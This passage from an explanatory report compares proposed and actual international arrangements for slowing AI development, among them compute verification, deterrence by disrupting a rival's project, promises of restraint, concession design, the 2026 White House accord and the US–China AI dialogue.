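*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, gives the other terms. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. If the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. To make this possible, the United States and China could each hold a kill switch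 for the other's new data centres, or they could build the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

This last term addresses the weakness Gan identifies, since new chips would no longer help a country that broke the agreement openly. It is less effective against a secret breach, because the cheating country could use the chips until someone noticed. It also requires each government to trust that its rival won't use a kill switch without cause.

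Plan A is optimistic about verification. It estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. It argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones.

That is reasonable while the open projects are moving, but during a pause a covert project only has to reach a fixed target. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research achieves only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would, yet it catches up in a year because it learns most of what it needs from the leader. A hidden 1 per cent might therefore matter, especially if the leader's research is public. But openness would also make secret work by the declared projects much harder, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*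 secrecy makes a safe pace hard to sustain.

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any pause the agreement game supports, although the comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins at a lower level of AI capability.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes stricter terms. Countries would limit the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient today, but that better training methods could weaken it by letting developers do more with the same number of chips. They add that the political will for it does not yet exist.

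### Threatening to disrupt a rival's project

Countries might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that a great power would attack a rival's AI infrastructure, by cyberattack or by force, to stop it from developing superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, and think it would lead both sides to hold back. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens it, and puts a probability on each:

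- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China disrupts American development enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that the threat slows AI development. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show that the threat works only if several things go right.

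The main objection is that an attack on a nuclear power's territory could escalate into a war that would also devastate the attacker, so the leader may doubt that the attack would ever come. Barrett's treaties face the same difficulty, but the punishment here would do far more harm. There is also no clear line at which an AI project becomes dangerous. A leader can add a few more chips at a time, and no single step seems worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter, and that a country could start with mild disruption to show where its limits are.

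The threat also depends on what rivals can see. A follower that misjudges the leader's progress may attack too early or too late. Delaney notes that someone who favours this kind of deterrence might therefore want data centres to be less secure, so that rivals could watch and reach them. But weak security also makes models easier to steal. A leader that takes the threat seriously has an incentive to protect its data centres and spread its training across many sites, which would make its progress harder to judge.

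A country that disrupted its rival's work while speeding up its own would probably provoke retaliation. Delaney expects that a government frightened enough to threaten such disruption would also be willing to limit its own development. Both sides would then want a way to check that the other was complying, so the threat could lead to a verified agreement. Whether that agreement would be worth risking war to reach depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without it.

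#### Promising not to exploit a lead

A rival that did not fear the winner would have less reason either to attack or to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead eliminates the risk of disaster if enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. (The restraint in their title is about how a country uses AI, not how fast it develops it.)

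Two obstacles could make it hard for the United States to promise credibly that it won't exploit a decisive lead in AI. It might gain so much from the lead that ordinary penalties for breaking the promise, such as damage to its reputation, wouldn't matter. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders find that they can suddenly dominate everyone else. A government planning to exploit its lead could make the same promise as an honest one while waiting to break it.

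A promise may still be useful, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead or would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that, given this uncertainty, the promise only has to make rivals confident enough not to start a war. Making them confident enough to stop racing may be harder, since racing is a much less drastic step than going to war.

### Concessions that do not reward danger

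An agreement could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In the earlier bargaining example, country A doubled country B's payment from 12.5 to 25 by first raising the risk from 5 to 10 per cent. If negotiators had based the payment on the original risk, A would have got 12.5 whether or not it raised the risk, and raising it would have meant losing another 25 if the talks had failed.

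The baseline date must already have passed when negotiators announce it. Otherwise countries will build up before it arrives, much as the HFC-23 factories raised their output of waste gas.

Recording the risk itself would work poorly, because nobody can measure it and governments have reasons to exaggerate it or pretend to doubt it. Countries would want to seem dangerous if doing so won them concessions. Computing power is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and examine how their owners use them.

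Suppose country A uses 100 units of computing power for training and country B uses 60, and an agreement requires each to halve the amount it uses at signing. If A first expands to 140, it can keep 70 units instead of 50. An equal limit of 40 units each would remove this incentive, since anything A added would sit idle. But A would lose much of its advantage and may refuse to sign. Halving what each country used on a past date would leave them with 50 and 30 units, which keeps A's lead without rewarding a last-minute expansion. B may then object that the agreement keeps it behind A. Combining the two rules, with limits that start at different levels and become equal over time, might be easier to accept.

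A limit on computing power doesn't stop a country from neglecting safety in the hope that others will pay for it. The matched safety research in Gan's game would help, because a country that cut its safety work would break the agreement.

Sticking to the rule is harder. Once A has raised the risk to 10 per cent, B faces an expected loss of 100 and would be better off conceding 25 to remove it. A knows this, so it may not believe B's promise never to reward added risk. B could make the promise more convincing by requiring other countries, or its own legislature, to approve any new concession. It could also offer only help that makes A's systems safer, such as test methods or money for repairs, without relaxing any limits on A or accepting new ones itself.

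### The White House accord

None of the agreements in force in late 2026 goes nearly this far. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Gan, it commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
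- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense. It does not require the companies to publish their audit results. All six companies are American, so the accord offers China no commitment to match.

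The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model of three companies it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but Gan finds that this achieves little on its own. If every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing companies would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, it would be 4 per cent. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each company could still choose its own speed.

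Gan does not model how well the audits work, so the accord could do more good than these figures suggest if auditors stopped companies from using systems the companies could not control. Auditors who learned to check how a company uses its computing power would also be needed later for any limit on speed.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue, but the terms quoted from their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. The countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November.

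Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

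Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's state news agency reported Xi's position more generally, as a call to work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but this may be the same understanding.

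The incident channel can be self-enforcing. Sending a warning does the sender little harm beyond embarrassment and can stop an accident from spreading back across the sender's border, and a country that never sends warnings can hardly expect to receive them. Sharing test methods could also make later limits easier to verify. Neither step affects how fast either country develops AI. The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check, since the same weapon can work with or without a person approving its actions.

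Trump ruled out going further for now. On the day he met Xi, he told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The dispute over chips also continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thinks both sides may prefer to build trust first on easier subjects such as farm trade. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
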